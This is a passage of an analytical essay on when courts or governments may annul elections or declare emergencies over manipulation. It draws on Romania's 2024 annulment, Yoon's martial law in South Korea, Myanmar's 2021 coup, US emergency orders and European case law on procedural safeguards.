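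A complete block is harder still under the Act. At a national regulator's request, a court can restrict access for four weeks at a time, but only if a platform persistently breaks the rules, causes serious harm and commits a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Election manipulation such as hidden political advertising would rarely meet these conditions. The Act's other tools take months, so it offers very little for the last week of a campaign.

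### Romania's second attempt

The Romanian government tried to fill that gap before the May 2025 rerun. In January it issued an emergency ordinance that required clear labels on political advertising and gave the largest platforms five hours to remove content once the Central Electoral Bureau ordered it. Platforms that did not comply risked fines of up to 5% of turnover.

These rules addressed the violation that the authorities had failed to stop in November 2024. But Romanian civil-society groups complained that the bureau treated ordinary people's opinions as unmarked political advertising and had them removed. Such removals were likely because platforms risked a huge fine for leaving an illegal post online but nothing for removing a lawful one, and five hours was little time to examine thousands of cases. A better rule would have let platforms hide a disputed post from recommendations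 during those hours while someone checked whether anyone had paid for it.

Simion, who lost the runoff, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the rerun as well, alleging interference by France and Moldova. The judges unanimously refused. The stricter rules may have helped produce an election the court could uphold, but the rerun differed from the first vote in too many other ways, including Georgescu's absence, to be sure.

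### When the threat appears days before the vote

The last-resort rule is hard to apply because none of these states measured whether its actions protected votes. Requiring a state to prove that labels or takedowns would fail would almost always prevent it from acting, while simply accepting its word would make the rule meaningless.

The French ruling suggests a workable middle position. The judges asked which milder measures were immediately available and required the government to keep looking for others, but they did not require the prime minister to try each one in turn and wait for it to fail. Applied to an election, this means officials must list the milder measures they can use in the time left and explain why each would fail against the particular manipulation campaign they face.

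Suppose investigators discover three days before a vote that someone is secretly paying hundreds of influencers. They can publish the evidence, freeze the payments, order labels on the videos and ask the platform to stop recommending them. If most of the audience has yet to see the videos, these steps may be enough. If millions have already watched them, labels and takedowns come too late, but a public statement can still reach the same people. Once voters know who paid for a video, they can judge it for themselves, which undoes much of the harm of the hidden payment.

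Postponing the vote is the next step. It is serious, because a government that can move election day can choose a date that favors it, but it doesn't cancel votes already cast. In Romania the judges could have postponed only the runoff and used the time to hear Georgescu and check the payments. They had no obvious legal basis for that, but their basis for annulling the election on their own initiative was also disputed.

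Annulment also needs a stronger justification than a block because a court cannot reverse it once the rerun has taken place. The French conditions depend on the block being temporary, so that a government can correct a mistake by lifting it. A court therefore has to look for alternatives before it annuls an election.

### When the state neglected the early measures

Some would say that a state that ignored easy safeguards should lose the right to use emergency measures. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state similarly cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. Without such a rule, a government could leave hidden advertising unpoliced, wait to see who wins, and declare an emergency only if it dislikes the result.

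A ministry's failure to take preventive measures should not bar a court from acting, because the right to a fair election belongs to the voters, who were not at fault. If a town fails to inspect a building and it catches fire, the fire brigade should still put the fire out. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 election because officials had failed to do their job, and it would have been strange to treat that failure as a reason to uphold the result. Grabenwarter adds that courts can only react to violations, and that the main responsibility for preventing them lies with legislators and regulators.

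So neglect of the safeguards should not rule out the last measure, but it should change the conditions for using it. It matters most whether the people who neglected the safeguards would gain from that measure. Kenya's electoral commission gained nothing from losing its case. In Romania, the governing parties had been responsible for the campaign rules and got a second chance at the presidency. When those responsible for the neglect would gain, the body that decides should be independent of the government and should require stronger proof of the violation than usual.

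A state also has a better excuse if it did not foresee the manipulation than if it failed to prepare after an earlier case. In 2024, few governments had rules for thousands of paid influencers who never named a candidate. But if a state has already annulled one election over hidden advertising and still has no working system for labelling such advertising and taking it down, a court would have good reason to doubt that a second annulment was really the last resort.

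## How can a real emergency be told from a pretext?

The last-resort rule works only if the threat is the real reason for acting. A government that wants to get rid of a rival can still list the milder measures and explain why each would fail. So someone has to examine the claim that there is an emergency. South Korea's Constitutional Court did this in unusual detail before it removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025.

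### How the Korean judges tested Yoon's claim

Yoon told the judges that he had declared martial law mainly because the opposition majority in parliament had paralysed the state and because he had to resolve suspicions of election fraud. His claims had some basis. According to the translation in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, there had been weaknesses in the election commission's security, and the judges shared some of the concern that parliament was using impeachment as a political weapon.

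Under Korean law, the war or comparable emergency needed for martial law must actually have occurred, must have severely disrupted public order and the work of the state, and must call for armed force. The judges compared Yoon's complaints with the state of the country on the night of the declaration:

- Parliament had introduced 22 impeachment motions since he took office, but only two impeachment proceedings were still open.
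- The laws he objected to were not in force, because he had sent them back or they had not yet been promulgated.
- The disputed budget was for 2025, so it could not have harmed the government in 2024, and only a committee had passed it.
- Suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis. The election commission had announced before the April 2024 parliamentary election that it had fixed most of the weaknesses, and it had opened round-the-clock camera footage of stored ballots to the public.

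The judges added that even if parliament had abused its powers, Yoon could have used ordinary remedies, such as sending bills back or contesting impeachments before the Constitutional Court. Yoon also argued that the decree was only a "warning" to the public about the opposition's conduct, but the judges answered that the Martial Law Act does not allow martial law for that purpose. The argument also weakened his case, because he would not have needed soldiers just to send a message.

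The procedure was as poor as the evidence. Yoon briefly told the prime minister and nine other cabinet members that he was about to declare martial law, but gave them no chance to discuss it. He did not announce when or where it would apply, and he did not promptly notify parliament.

The judges required a crisis that existed objectively. They did not accuse Yoon of inventing his fears, and they wrote that his view of parliament deserved political respect. An objective test is easier to apply because judges can check dates, budgets and laws without having to determine what a president believed. But it cannot catch a president who uses a real emergency as a pretext. If North Korea had shelled a border town that evening, Yoon might have met this part of the test and still used the soldiers against parliament.

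The judges also had time that their Romanian colleagues lacked, because parliament had already voted to end martial law. They held eleven hearings in January and February 2025, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, and their decision ran to 114 pages, as Won notes. They credited parliament's vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who were slow to carry out their orders, and they refused to count the quick end of martial law in Yoon's favour.

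On 9 July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for Yoon, as Kim (2026) reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The courts found that he had violated cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsified the official proclamation to hide this, later destroyed the document, and used his security forces to resist arrest. The falsified record shows that he knew the law required a step he had skipped, though not that he thought the crisis was fake. Yoon also received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was still appealing at the time.

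### Myanmar, where no independent court could ask

On 1 February 2021, hours before Myanmar's new parliament was due to meet, soldiers detained President Win Myint and Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's civilian leader. Her party, the National League for Democracy, had won 396 of the 476 contested seats in the November 2020 election, and the military's allied party had won 33. The military said it had found millions of irregularities in the voter lists.

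The generals had one fair complaint. The election commission had rejected their allegations a few days earlier, and it was doubtful that any court could overrule the commission, because the constitution made its decisions on elections final. But the generals' evidence concerned voter lists, not votes. A name appearing twice on a list does not mean that somebody voted twice, and polling staff marked voters' fingers with indelible ink to prevent it.

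The constitution allowed an emergency of this kind only if somebody was trying to take over the country by insurgency, violence or other wrongful force. Errors in a voter list do not meet that test, and the only people trying to take over by force at the time were those who declared the emergency. The power to declare it belonged to the president, Win Myint, who later testified that officers had pressed him to resign on health grounds and that he had refused. While he was in detention, a vice-president nominated by the military became acting president, signed the declaration and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

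Myanmar still had courts and an election commission, but the junta chose their members. It replaced Supreme Court judges within days. Its new commission annulled the election in July 2021, and a court convicted Suu Kyi of election fraud in a closed trial in 2022. None of these bodies could realistically have ruled against Min Aung Hlaing, so their findings are worth very little as evidence, even though a democracy might also respond to a stolen election with an official inquiry, an annulment and a criminal conviction.

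Myanmar's constitution normally allowed one year of emergency and two six-month extensions. The generals kept the emergency going for four and a half years, until July 2025. That December they began holding an election that excluded the party that had won in 2020.

### The law of derogation

International law has its own test for emergencies. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, permit derogation, a formally declared, temporary suspension of some human rights duties. Under both treaties:

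- An emergency must threaten the life of the nation.
- The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires.
- It must notify an international official of what it has suspended and why.
- Some rights, such as the ban on torture, stay in force whatever happens.

The Covenant also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially, which gives courts and other governments a date, a reason and a list of measures to check.

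The closest precedent for a false emergency around an election is the Greek coup of April 1967, when army officers seized power about five weeks before a parliamentary election and claimed to be preventing a Communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Strasbourg court did, said a government has to show that the danger is actual or imminent, affects the whole nation, threatens the organised life of the community, and is too serious for normal measures. The Greek officers had not shown this, and Greece left the Council of Europe rather than face the consequences.

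Strasbourg judges have rarely been so strict since. They usually accept a government's word that an emergency exists and concentrate on its response. After the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, for example, they accepted the emergency but found that the long detention of journalists had gone further than the situation strictly required. They show this restraint because governments know more about threats than foreign judges do. But they therefore pay little attention to whether an emergency existed, the question the Korean judges examined most closely.

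The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts wrote in 1984 to clarify what the Covenant permits, are stricter. They put the burden of justification on the state and require it to proclaim an emergency in good faith, after an objective assessment. A threat counts if it endangers the population's safety, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect people's rights. An influence campaign might meet this last condition if it made a free election impossible. Hidden payments to influencers would hardly meet it, because voters could still choose and courts could still punish the payers. The principles are not binding, but lawyers often cite them.

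Derogation law had almost no effect on the three cases that matter most here. Myanmar has never joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. President Yoon's martial law decree in South Korea ended within hours, before any other state could respond. Romania did not declare an emergency.

### Tests of purpose

Judges who want to know the real reason for a measure, and not only whether a threat existed, have two well-known tests. One comes from Article 18 of the European Convention, which lets a state restrict a right only for the purposes the Convention allows. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the Georgian authorities had detained Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister, on suspicion of corruption. One night in December 2013, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the death of an earlier prime minister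 and about a former president's bank accounts.

The Strasbourg judges recognised that officials often have several purposes at once, so they look for the predominant purpose, the one that really drove the authorities, and treat the measure as abusive if that purpose is improper. The predominant purpose can change over time. The judges found that Merabishvili's detention had begun for a proper reason, but that by December its predominant purpose was to get information out of him. They may infer the purpose from the circumstances, without a confession or a leaked memo.

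The judges found a violation by only nine votes to eight, so even judges who agree on the method can disagree about the evidence of purpose. Still, the idea that purposes change is useful for judging emergencies, because a measure adopted in good faith can become a pretext if officials find it useful for other ends. In 2020 the court applied Article 18 to the case of Selahattin Demirtaş, a Turkish opposition leader who was in detention during a referendum and a presidential campaign after the attempted coup. The judges concluded that his detention was really meant to stifle political debate, although the coup attempt was real.

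Article 18 applies only together with another Convention right, which would have been a problem for Georgescu too. The Convention did not protect his candidacy for president, so the European Court of Human Rights did not need to consider the real purpose of the annulment.

The main precedent in the United States concerns the 2020 census. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, wanted to ask everyone whether they were citizens, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated one, and that the evidence could have supported Ross's choice. But five of the nine justices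 found that his explanation "seems to have been contrived", and sent the matter back. The government then dropped the question.

The challengers would probably have lost without those documents, so the test depends on a court's power to make the government hand over its files. It also has a loophole, because the law the justices applied covers federal agencies but not decisions the president makes personally. Officials who have read the judgment may also be more careful about what they write in emails.

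### An election emergency in the United States

The United States has been in a declared national emergency over foreign election interference since September 2018. Executive Order 13848, which Donald Trump signed that month, authorises sanctions on foreigners who interfere, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2018). Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency lapses each year unless the president renews it, and both Joe Biden and Trump have done so. Biden used the order at the end of 2024 to sanction Iranian and Russian actors.

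The US national emergency over foreign election interference addresses a real threat, grants a narrow power and expires each year unless renewed, although eight renewals in a row suggest that the expiry date does little to limit it. Its rationale also covers AI-enabled manipulation, because the threat it names includes covert propaganda and disinformation. Until recently, the renewal notices stated that there was "no evidence" of a foreign power altering the outcome of any US election. The statement appears in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Foreign Interference* (2025), but the 2026 notice of the same title omits it without offering new evidence.

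The omission matters because some of Trump's supporters wanted the emergency to do more. In February 2026, PBS News obtained a 17-page draft order that would have declared an emergency over foreign interference and used it to require identification at the polls, hand-counted ballots, and re-registration with proof of citizenship. Trump denied considering it (Landers 2026, *Trump says he's not mulling a draft executive order*). In August, when a talk-show host called for an election emergency, Trump answered that "stranger things have happened".

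The plan's legal basis was very weak. Peter Ticktin, a lawyer who promoted it, relied on the National Emergencies Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to Democracy Docket's *Read the laughable legal memo*. The second statute lets a president block foreign property and transactions, which is why Biden could impose sanctions, but it does not mention voter registration or ballots. The election-law scholar Rick Hasen found no power over elections in any of the roughly 50 emergency statutes, as Cohen (2026) notes in *Could Trump take over voting by declaring a ‘national emergency’?*. Elizabeth Goitein, an expert on emergency powers, explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) that an American president's emergency powers come mainly from Congress, not from the constitution.

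Ticktin made the advocates' purpose unusually clear by arguing in public that taking over the election was the only way for Republicans to win. The draft rested on a debunked theory that China had manipulated the 2020 vote.

Trump tried to change the voting rules without declaring a new emergency. An executive order in March 2026 told the Department of Homeland Security to compile lists of citizens and the Postal Service to restrict which voters could receive ballots by mail. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lifts block on Trump mail voting executive order* (2026) reports that in August the Court lifted an initial block on the order, reasoning that it instructed officials and did not yet require anything of the states. Roll Call's *Supreme Court blocks efforts to stop mail voting this fall* (2026) reports that once the Postal Service had written a rule, the justices kept it on hold for the November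 midterms. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the rule might be lawful but came too late for state officials to carry out.

The midterms then ran normally. Bauer (2026), in *Why the Trump Election Interference Strategy Failed*, counts the courts among the main reasons. By mid-October, at least 34 federal district court decisions had gone against the administration's election measures, 12 of them by Republican-appointed judges. The administration's factual claims had also failed when checked. It alleged that thousands of non-citizens were registered to vote in Nevada, but state officials checked the names and found none. Bauer admits that nobody outside the White House knows why Trump did not declare an emergency, and suggests that polling, legal advice or resistance within the party may have contributed. Most of the court orders were temporary, so the question is likely to return before 2028,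 as Hutzler (2026) explains in *The midterms are over, but Trump’s legal assault on voting continues*.

### Do emergencies lead to democratic decline?

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied whether states of emergency go together with democratic erosion in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Their first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revision, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. That is a large change for the same countries and years, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

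Both percentages are relative. If four in 100 democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, a 59% increase would raise the number to about six, and a 75% increase would raise it to seven. Most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The research is therefore a useful warning about emergencies in general, but it can't reliably predict how a particular one will turn out.

It is also hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already plans to weaken parliament has a reason to declare an emergency, so the decline may begin before the declaration. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and can also make it worse. The damage might also come from the crisis that prompted the declaration. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mostly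 by building up the state's apparatus and poisoning politics, and less through emergency powers.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare democracies that faced similar crises but differed in whether they declared an emergency. Such pairs are rare, and leaders who decline to use emergency powers probably differ in other ways from those who use them.

Counting declared emergencies also misses governments that do the same things without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute says India's government has relied on presidential orders that amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree". Such a count would also leave out Romania and Trump's order on mail voting. It would include Yoon's decree, even though parliament and the courts stopped it from leading to lasting autocracy.

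### Four signs, and where they fail

Outsiders can rarely prove a government's motive, but they can look for signs that are easy for an honest government to show and hard for a dishonest one to fake.

In Myanmar, the people who declared the emergency received all the power it created. Such a gain is a reason to ask for more evidence, but it proves little on its own, because a government that stops a real attack on an election often benefits too.

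*Has the state published its evidence?* The Korean judges could reject Yoon's claims because they could compare them with budgets, laws and the election commission's records. In Nevada, officials checked a list of names. Intelligence services sometimes have good reasons to keep sources secret, but they can usually release enough for somebody to test the main claim.

*Does the measure end by itself?* If a measure has an end date, the government must justify it again to extend it. An end date helps little if renewal is routine, as with the American emergency of 2018. In Myanmar, the generals extended the emergency past its normal limit.

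*Can a court rule against the leader?* Yoon lost before judges who included one of his own appointees. He had been involved in attempts to locate a former chief justice for possible arrest, which the judges saw as pressure on serving judges. Trying to escape court review is among the strongest signs of a pretext, because a leader with a good case has less to fear from review.

| Sign | South Korea, 2024 | Myanmar, 2021 | Romania, 2024 |
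|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained? | Yoon would have gained control over a parliament that opposed him | The military took over the whole state | The governing parties got a second chance at the presidency, and the president stayed in office longer; the judges gained nothing obvious |
| Did the state publish its evidence? | No evidence of election fraud that stood up in court | Claims about voter lists, which the election commission had rejected | Short intelligence summaries, two days before the ruling; no full report since |
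| Did the measure end by itself? | No end date; parliament ended it within hours | No; it lasted four and a half years | Yes, with a rerun five months later, though Georgescu's exclusion had no end date |
| Could the people who acted lose in court? | Yes, and Yoon did | No | No; the highest court made the decision itself |

The signs clearly indicate that the emergencies claimed in South Korea and Myanmar did not exist. Judges examined Yoon's claims and rejected them, whereas Min Aung Hlaing prevented any independent judge from examining his.

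The Romanian case is unclear. The governing parties stood to gain, but their joint candidate came third in the rerun and missed the runoff. That isn't what one would expect from a well-planned plot, though it doesn't rule out a badly planned one. The judges acted on published papers about a campaign that had certainly broken some rules. We can't tell from the signs whether they acted honestly in a hurry or wanted to keep a particular candidate out, and it's quite possible that some of the nine had both motives.

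These signs are hard to apply partly because they were designed to judge the actions of presidents and generals. A court can check a government, but a check on the highest court has to come earlier, through a hearing and a reasoned judgment, or from a body outside the country. In Romania, Georgescu was not given a hearing, and the European judges had no jurisdiction.

The signs can also mislead in both directions. A government with strong secret evidence may seem to be using a pretext because it cannot publish that evidence. A careful government could publish accurate evidence, set an end date and obey the courts even though it chose the measure to hurt a rival, and outsiders would probably never find out. But a government that accepts all these limits has much less room to do harm, whatever its motive.

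## What procedures would make a drastic intervention acceptable?

Nobody inside a country can overrule its highest court, so the safeguards against a bad annulment have to be in the procedure. In *Mugemangango v. Belgium* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights set three requirements for any body that settles a dispute about election results. The body must be impartial, national law must limit its discretion precisely enough, and its procedure must lead to a fair, objective and sufficiently reasoned decision.

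The applicant had stood for Belgium's Walloon regional parliament in 2014. By one calculation, his list was 14 votes short of qualifying for a further share of seats, and he asked for a recount. A committee of seven members drawn by lot agreed with him. The full parliament refused by a simple majority, and his direct opponents took part in the vote. It didn't explain why it had rejected the committee's advice.

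The candidate had received a public hearing, with a lawyer, and written reasons. The European Court of Human Rights still found the safeguards insufficient, because no rule entitled him to them and the parliament had improvised them for his case. This matters especially in emergencies, when officials usually improvise. The judgment concerns elections to a legislature, but the Venice Commission wants similar safeguards for presidential elections and says they matter more when judges have wider discretion.

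### Who may start the case?

European guidelines let every candidate and every registered voter in a constituency contest the result, though a state may require a minimum number of voters to act together. In most countries, judges act only on a complaint. One argument for letting them start a case themselves is that a court with a duty to oversee elections otherwise could not act when it learned of major fraud. The Venice Commission replies that dissatisfied candidates can be expected to complain if there is evidence. It adds that short deadlines for complaints lose their value if a court can act after they expire.

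In Romania, people complained after the intelligence papers became public, but the deadline had passed. With a better rule on deadlines, the Constitutional Court would not have needed to open a case itself. Norway's 2023 Election Act allows four days after election day for most complaints, which is enough time to notice a miscount but not to discover hidden payments. Election law could reopen the complaint period for a few days whenever an official body publishes important new evidence. Judges would then have a complainant, a respondent and a defined accusation.

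Norway's National Electoral Committee decides election complaints. Once it has dealt with all of them, it considers whether the errors together probably changed the distribution of seats, and it may include errors that nobody complained about. This lets the committee assess the election as a whole without choosing its own cases. But somebody still has to complain, and if every large party buys unlabelled videos, perhaps none of them will want to. An independent electoral authority should therefore be able to refer a case to the court.

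### Who must be heard, and how quickly?

The Venice Commission says that anyone who would lose an office through an annulment must be able to submit arguments and evidence, even when judges act on their own initiative. It would require the court to include the affected candidates and the electoral authorities in the case. In Romania, the court would have had to include Elena Lasconi, who lost her place in the runoff although the annulment ruling did not accuse her of anything. TikTok should have been included too, because it held much of the evidence.

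A hearing can be short. Norway's committee normally decides on paper and holds an oral hearing only for special reasons. Officials who took part in the election must answer its questions even if a duty of confidentiality would usually prevent them. The Election Act expressly lets complainants respond to the authorities' account, but it leaves that right to general administrative law for candidates who might lose their seats, although they need it most in an annulment case.

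The Venice Commission also recommends two stages, with the highest electoral body deciding and the highest court reviewing the decision. In Romania, the Constitutional Court's ruling was the only stage. APADOR-CH's *The 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards* argues that the Court should reconsider its ruling in light of the Commission's report, though the group thought this unlikely. Asking judges to reverse themselves is a poor substitute for having another body consider the case first.

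Under the guidelines, complainants should have three to five days to file and a first-instance body three to five days to decide, but disputes about campaign finance may need longer. Kenya's constitution gives its Supreme Court 14 days to decide a challenge to a presidential election. In 2017 that was enough time for the judges to hear both sides and send experts to the electoral commission. Malawi's judges took more than eight months to annul a presidential election, and the president stayed in power in the meantime. Two weeks seems a reasonable limit for a presidential election because it is long enough to check payments and advertising labels, and prosecutors can pursue questions that take longer.

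### Who governs in the meantime, and who may run again?

Norway's constitution, printed in the Storting's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), keeps the newly elected members in office until a new election has been approved. This rule works for a parliament of 169 members when only some seats are in doubt, but for a presidency it would give the office to the person whose victory is in question.

The usual alternative is to leave the outgoing president in place, as Romania did. Klaus Iohannis stayed until he resigned in February 2025, when parliament was about to vote on suspending him. Ilie Bolojan, the president of the Senate, then took over until the rerun. This was not neutral either, because Bolojan belonged to the National Liberal Party, one of the governing parties that the annulment had given a second chance. The Venice Commission allows a replacement only under a clear constitutional rule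 and wants the interim period to be as short as possible.

Kenya's constitution offers a better model. From the day of a presidential election until the new president takes office, whoever holds the office may not appoint judges, or appoint or dismiss ministers. A caretaker with reduced powers gains less from a long delay, whichever party they belong to. The drawback is that the country has a weak president if there is a real crisis.

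The Commission's 2009 survey found that most of the countries it covered did not bar a candidate whose violations had caused an annulment from running again. In Sweden, parties by custom do not nominate such a candidate again. Norway reuses the original candidate lists and removes only people who have died or become ineligible. A candidate may therefore keep the fame gained by cheating, but the state can still prosecute and impose any ban the law provides for the offence.

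Romania's judges instead ordered candidates to register again. This opened the way to Georgescu's exclusion and let the governing parties, which had run separately in November, unite behind one candidate. Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, had not stood in the first election. Under the Norwegian rule, he could not have become president in 2025. Reopening the list lets politicians change who is running after seeing how people voted, even if many Romanians are probably glad that Dan could run. Keeping the original list is the safer default, and no one should be removed from it without first having a separate hearing about their own conduct.

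### Secret intelligence

The Venice Commission says that judges must not base an annulment solely on classified intelligence, which may serve only as context. In practice, judges could use intelligence to decide where to look or to understand why a case is urgent, but the public evidence would have to be enough to support the ruling. Otherwise voters would have to trust agencies that work for the government.

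The Romanian ruling formally met this standard, because Iohannis had declassified the papers two days earlier. But the Commission's reason for the standard is that the public must be able to verify the decision, and nobody could verify a figure such as 25,000 TikTok accounts from a summary that did not explain how the agency had counted them. Roghină also criticises the judges' reliance on declassified information.

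The European Court of Human Rights has dealt with undisclosed evidence mostly in security and terrorism cases. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017), officials had withdrawn a man's security clearance on the basis of a document that neither he nor his lawyer could read. The Court accepted this, largely because the Czech courts had seen the whole file and could overturn the decision. In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), Romania had expelled two Pakistani students as a security threat while telling them almost nothing about the accusations against them. The Court found a violation, although the Romanian courts had seen the secret file.

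*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) is the most useful precedent. It concerned foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial. Each had a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret material and argues for the suspect in closed sessions. After reading the material, the advocate may not discuss the case with the suspect without permission. If the secret evidence is that the suspect was in Paris on a certain day, the advocate cannot ask the suspect where they were.

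The judges held that special advocates could make up for secrecy only if the suspects knew enough about the allegations to give them useful instructions. The government had openly shown that one suspect had moved large sums through a bank account and that another had raised money by fraud. But it had kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, and the judges found that this violated both suspects' right to challenge their detention. A court that annulled an election over foreign interference could easily repeat the mistake by publishing the payments and keeping the foreign link secret.

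None of these rulings binds an election court directly, because the Strasbourg judges place election disputes outside the right to a fair trial. In *Mugemangango*, however, they derived some similar guarantees from the right to free elections. The table compares the options, with rough estimates of how long each would take in an election case.

| Method | Time needed | Risk to sources | What the candidate can contest |
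|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full file | Several days to remove names | High | Everything |
| Publish a summary | One to three days | Low to moderate | The conclusions, but not the data behind them |
| Judges read the file alone | A day or two | Low | Almost nothing |
| Special advocate | Two to four days if vetted lawyers are ready, otherwise weeks | Low | The evidence, through a lawyer who cannot ask the candidate about it |
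| Court orders platforms and banks to supply the same facts | Several days | Very low, though the request may reveal what the agency knows | Everything the companies supply |

A special advocate would have helped in Romania even without Georgescu's instructions. A lawyer with access to the full file could have asked how the agency had identified the network, how often its method flagged innocent users, and why it thought 797 dormant accounts dated from 2016. Countries that want this option need to vet a small group of lawyers well before an election. Romanian law let lawyers with a security certificate read classified files, but in the case of the Pakistani students, getting a certificate could take longer than the proceedings.

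Asking companies for the facts is usually better than relying on intelligence alone. TikTok had already confirmed $381,000 in payments, so the judges could have asked it for the records and let Georgescu respond to them. The court would then have used the intelligence to find evidence that everyone could examine.

The Venice rule may force a court to leave a manipulated result in place. The only evidence against a careful foreign intelligence service may come from an intercepted call or an informant that the agency cannot disclose, or from an ally that forbids its use. This risk seems acceptable, because if courts could annul elections on secret evidence, a government could remove any winner by claiming to have some.

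### Norway, Malta and Ackerman

Norway's parliament can also order a new election when something extraordinary has kept a significant portion of the electorate from voting. *Grunnlovsforslag 11 (2019–2020)* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), the cross-party proposal behind the clause, explains that this requires the votes of two-thirds of all 169 members, or at least 113, however many attend. The outgoing parliament must decide before the new one meets, and the new one cannot reverse the decision. If parliament cannot meet, the government may postpone voting by up to seven days, but it cannot order a rerun.

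Under the Norwegian rule, a third of the members can therefore stop a government from cancelling its own defeat. The rule protects an established opposition much better than it protects a newcomer. Georgescu had no party in parliament, so every member voting under this rule would have belonged to a rival camp, and some would have been about to lose their seats. The Venice Commission suggests that constitutional courts could receive similar emergency powers if they acted on clear evidence.

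In Malta, one body suspends an election and another decides whether to annul it. Under Article 56 of the constitution, the Electoral Commission must suspend a parliamentary election if it has reasonable grounds to believe that foreign interference is serious enough to affect the result. It must then refer the matter to the Constitutional Court at once. Any voter can also go to the court within three days of the official result. The court can annul the election everywhere or only in some districts. If it does, it must have a new one held as early as possible.

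The weak point is the term "foreign interference", which the constitution leaves to ordinary legislation. The Foreign Interference Act of 1982, quoted in International IDEA's *Is there a ban on donations from foreign interests to political parties?*, barred foreigners from "any activity of a political nature" in the months before an election. Sant (2023), in *Foreign interference*, recalls that the Labour government introduced the law because German and Italian Christian Democrats had been supporting the opposition, by speaking up for it abroad and contributing to public meetings in Malta. Sant, who later led the Labour Party himself, adds that the law caused controversy in Europe and was eventually dismantled. A government can thus define its opponents' foreign supporters as the threat. The constitution offers some protection by requiring a special parliamentary procedure to change the definition,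 but this makes a bad definition just as hard to change as a good one.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they last. A president could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority in the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and any later extension 80%, so just over a fifth of the members could eventually end the emergency by refusing to renew it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60% for later renewals.

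Ackerman's plan is a much weaker check at the start of an emergency, when legislators are most afraid. Six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Senate passed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, by 98 votes to one. The plan also can't limit an annulment, which takes full effect on the first day and leaves nothing to renew. But it could limit what follows, such as a blocked platform or an outgoing president's extra months in office. If Romania had applied the plan's schedule from 21 December 2024, when Iohannis's term was due to end, keeping an interim president until the rerun in May would eventually have required the support of 70% of parliament.

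When a renewal fails, emergency powers can lapse, but the country still needs a president. The law would have to specify what happens then, and the governing parties should like that outcome less than a prompt election. Handing the office to a politician from their own side, for example, would give them no reason to hurry.

### How sure is sure enough?

Whoever decides still needs to know how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that manipulation was both real and decisive, *F* the harm of acting when it was not, and *M* the harm of failing to act when it was. If a court annuls, it risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, it risks *p* × *M*. Annulling is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

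*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal convictions in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968). Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so they can be measured in any common unit.

Suppose wrongly annulling a presidential election does 9 units of harm, because it discards millions of valid votes, leaves somebody in office without a mandate, and convinces the winner's supporters that judges can take away their victories. Leaving a manipulated result in place does 3 units, because this president has modest powers and parliament can resist. The court should then annul only if *p* is above 9/(9 + 3), or 75%.

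Suppose the court is considering postponing the runoff for a week while it checks the evidence. If the suspicion turns out to be false, the same two candidates face the same voters a week later, so *F* falls to 1. With *M* still at 3, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. The threshold is lower because a mistake does less harm when the court can undo it. But a postponement doesn't remove the manipulation. If the extra week has only a 50% chance of revealing the truth in time, the court avoids an average of 1.5 units of harm when the suspicion is true, and the threshold rises to 40%.

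Countries' legal standards for rerunning an election imply different judgements about how bad an uncorrected manipulation is compared with a needless rerun. Norway's "more likely than not" standard treats them as equally bad. A standard that a 20% chance would satisfy treats the uncorrected manipulation as four times as bad. By this comparison, Austria's lenient standard looks more reasonable, because its 2016 rerun had the same two candidates and a needless rerun would therefore have done relatively little harm.

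The formula also makes it easy for judges to bring in arguments that have nothing to do with the campaign. If they believe that the winner would abolish elections, they may raise *M* from 3 to 27, which lowers the threshold for annulment from 75% to 25%. They could then annul the election on weak evidence about the campaign because they fear the candidate. To prevent this, parliament should fix the standard before the election, when nobody knows who will win.

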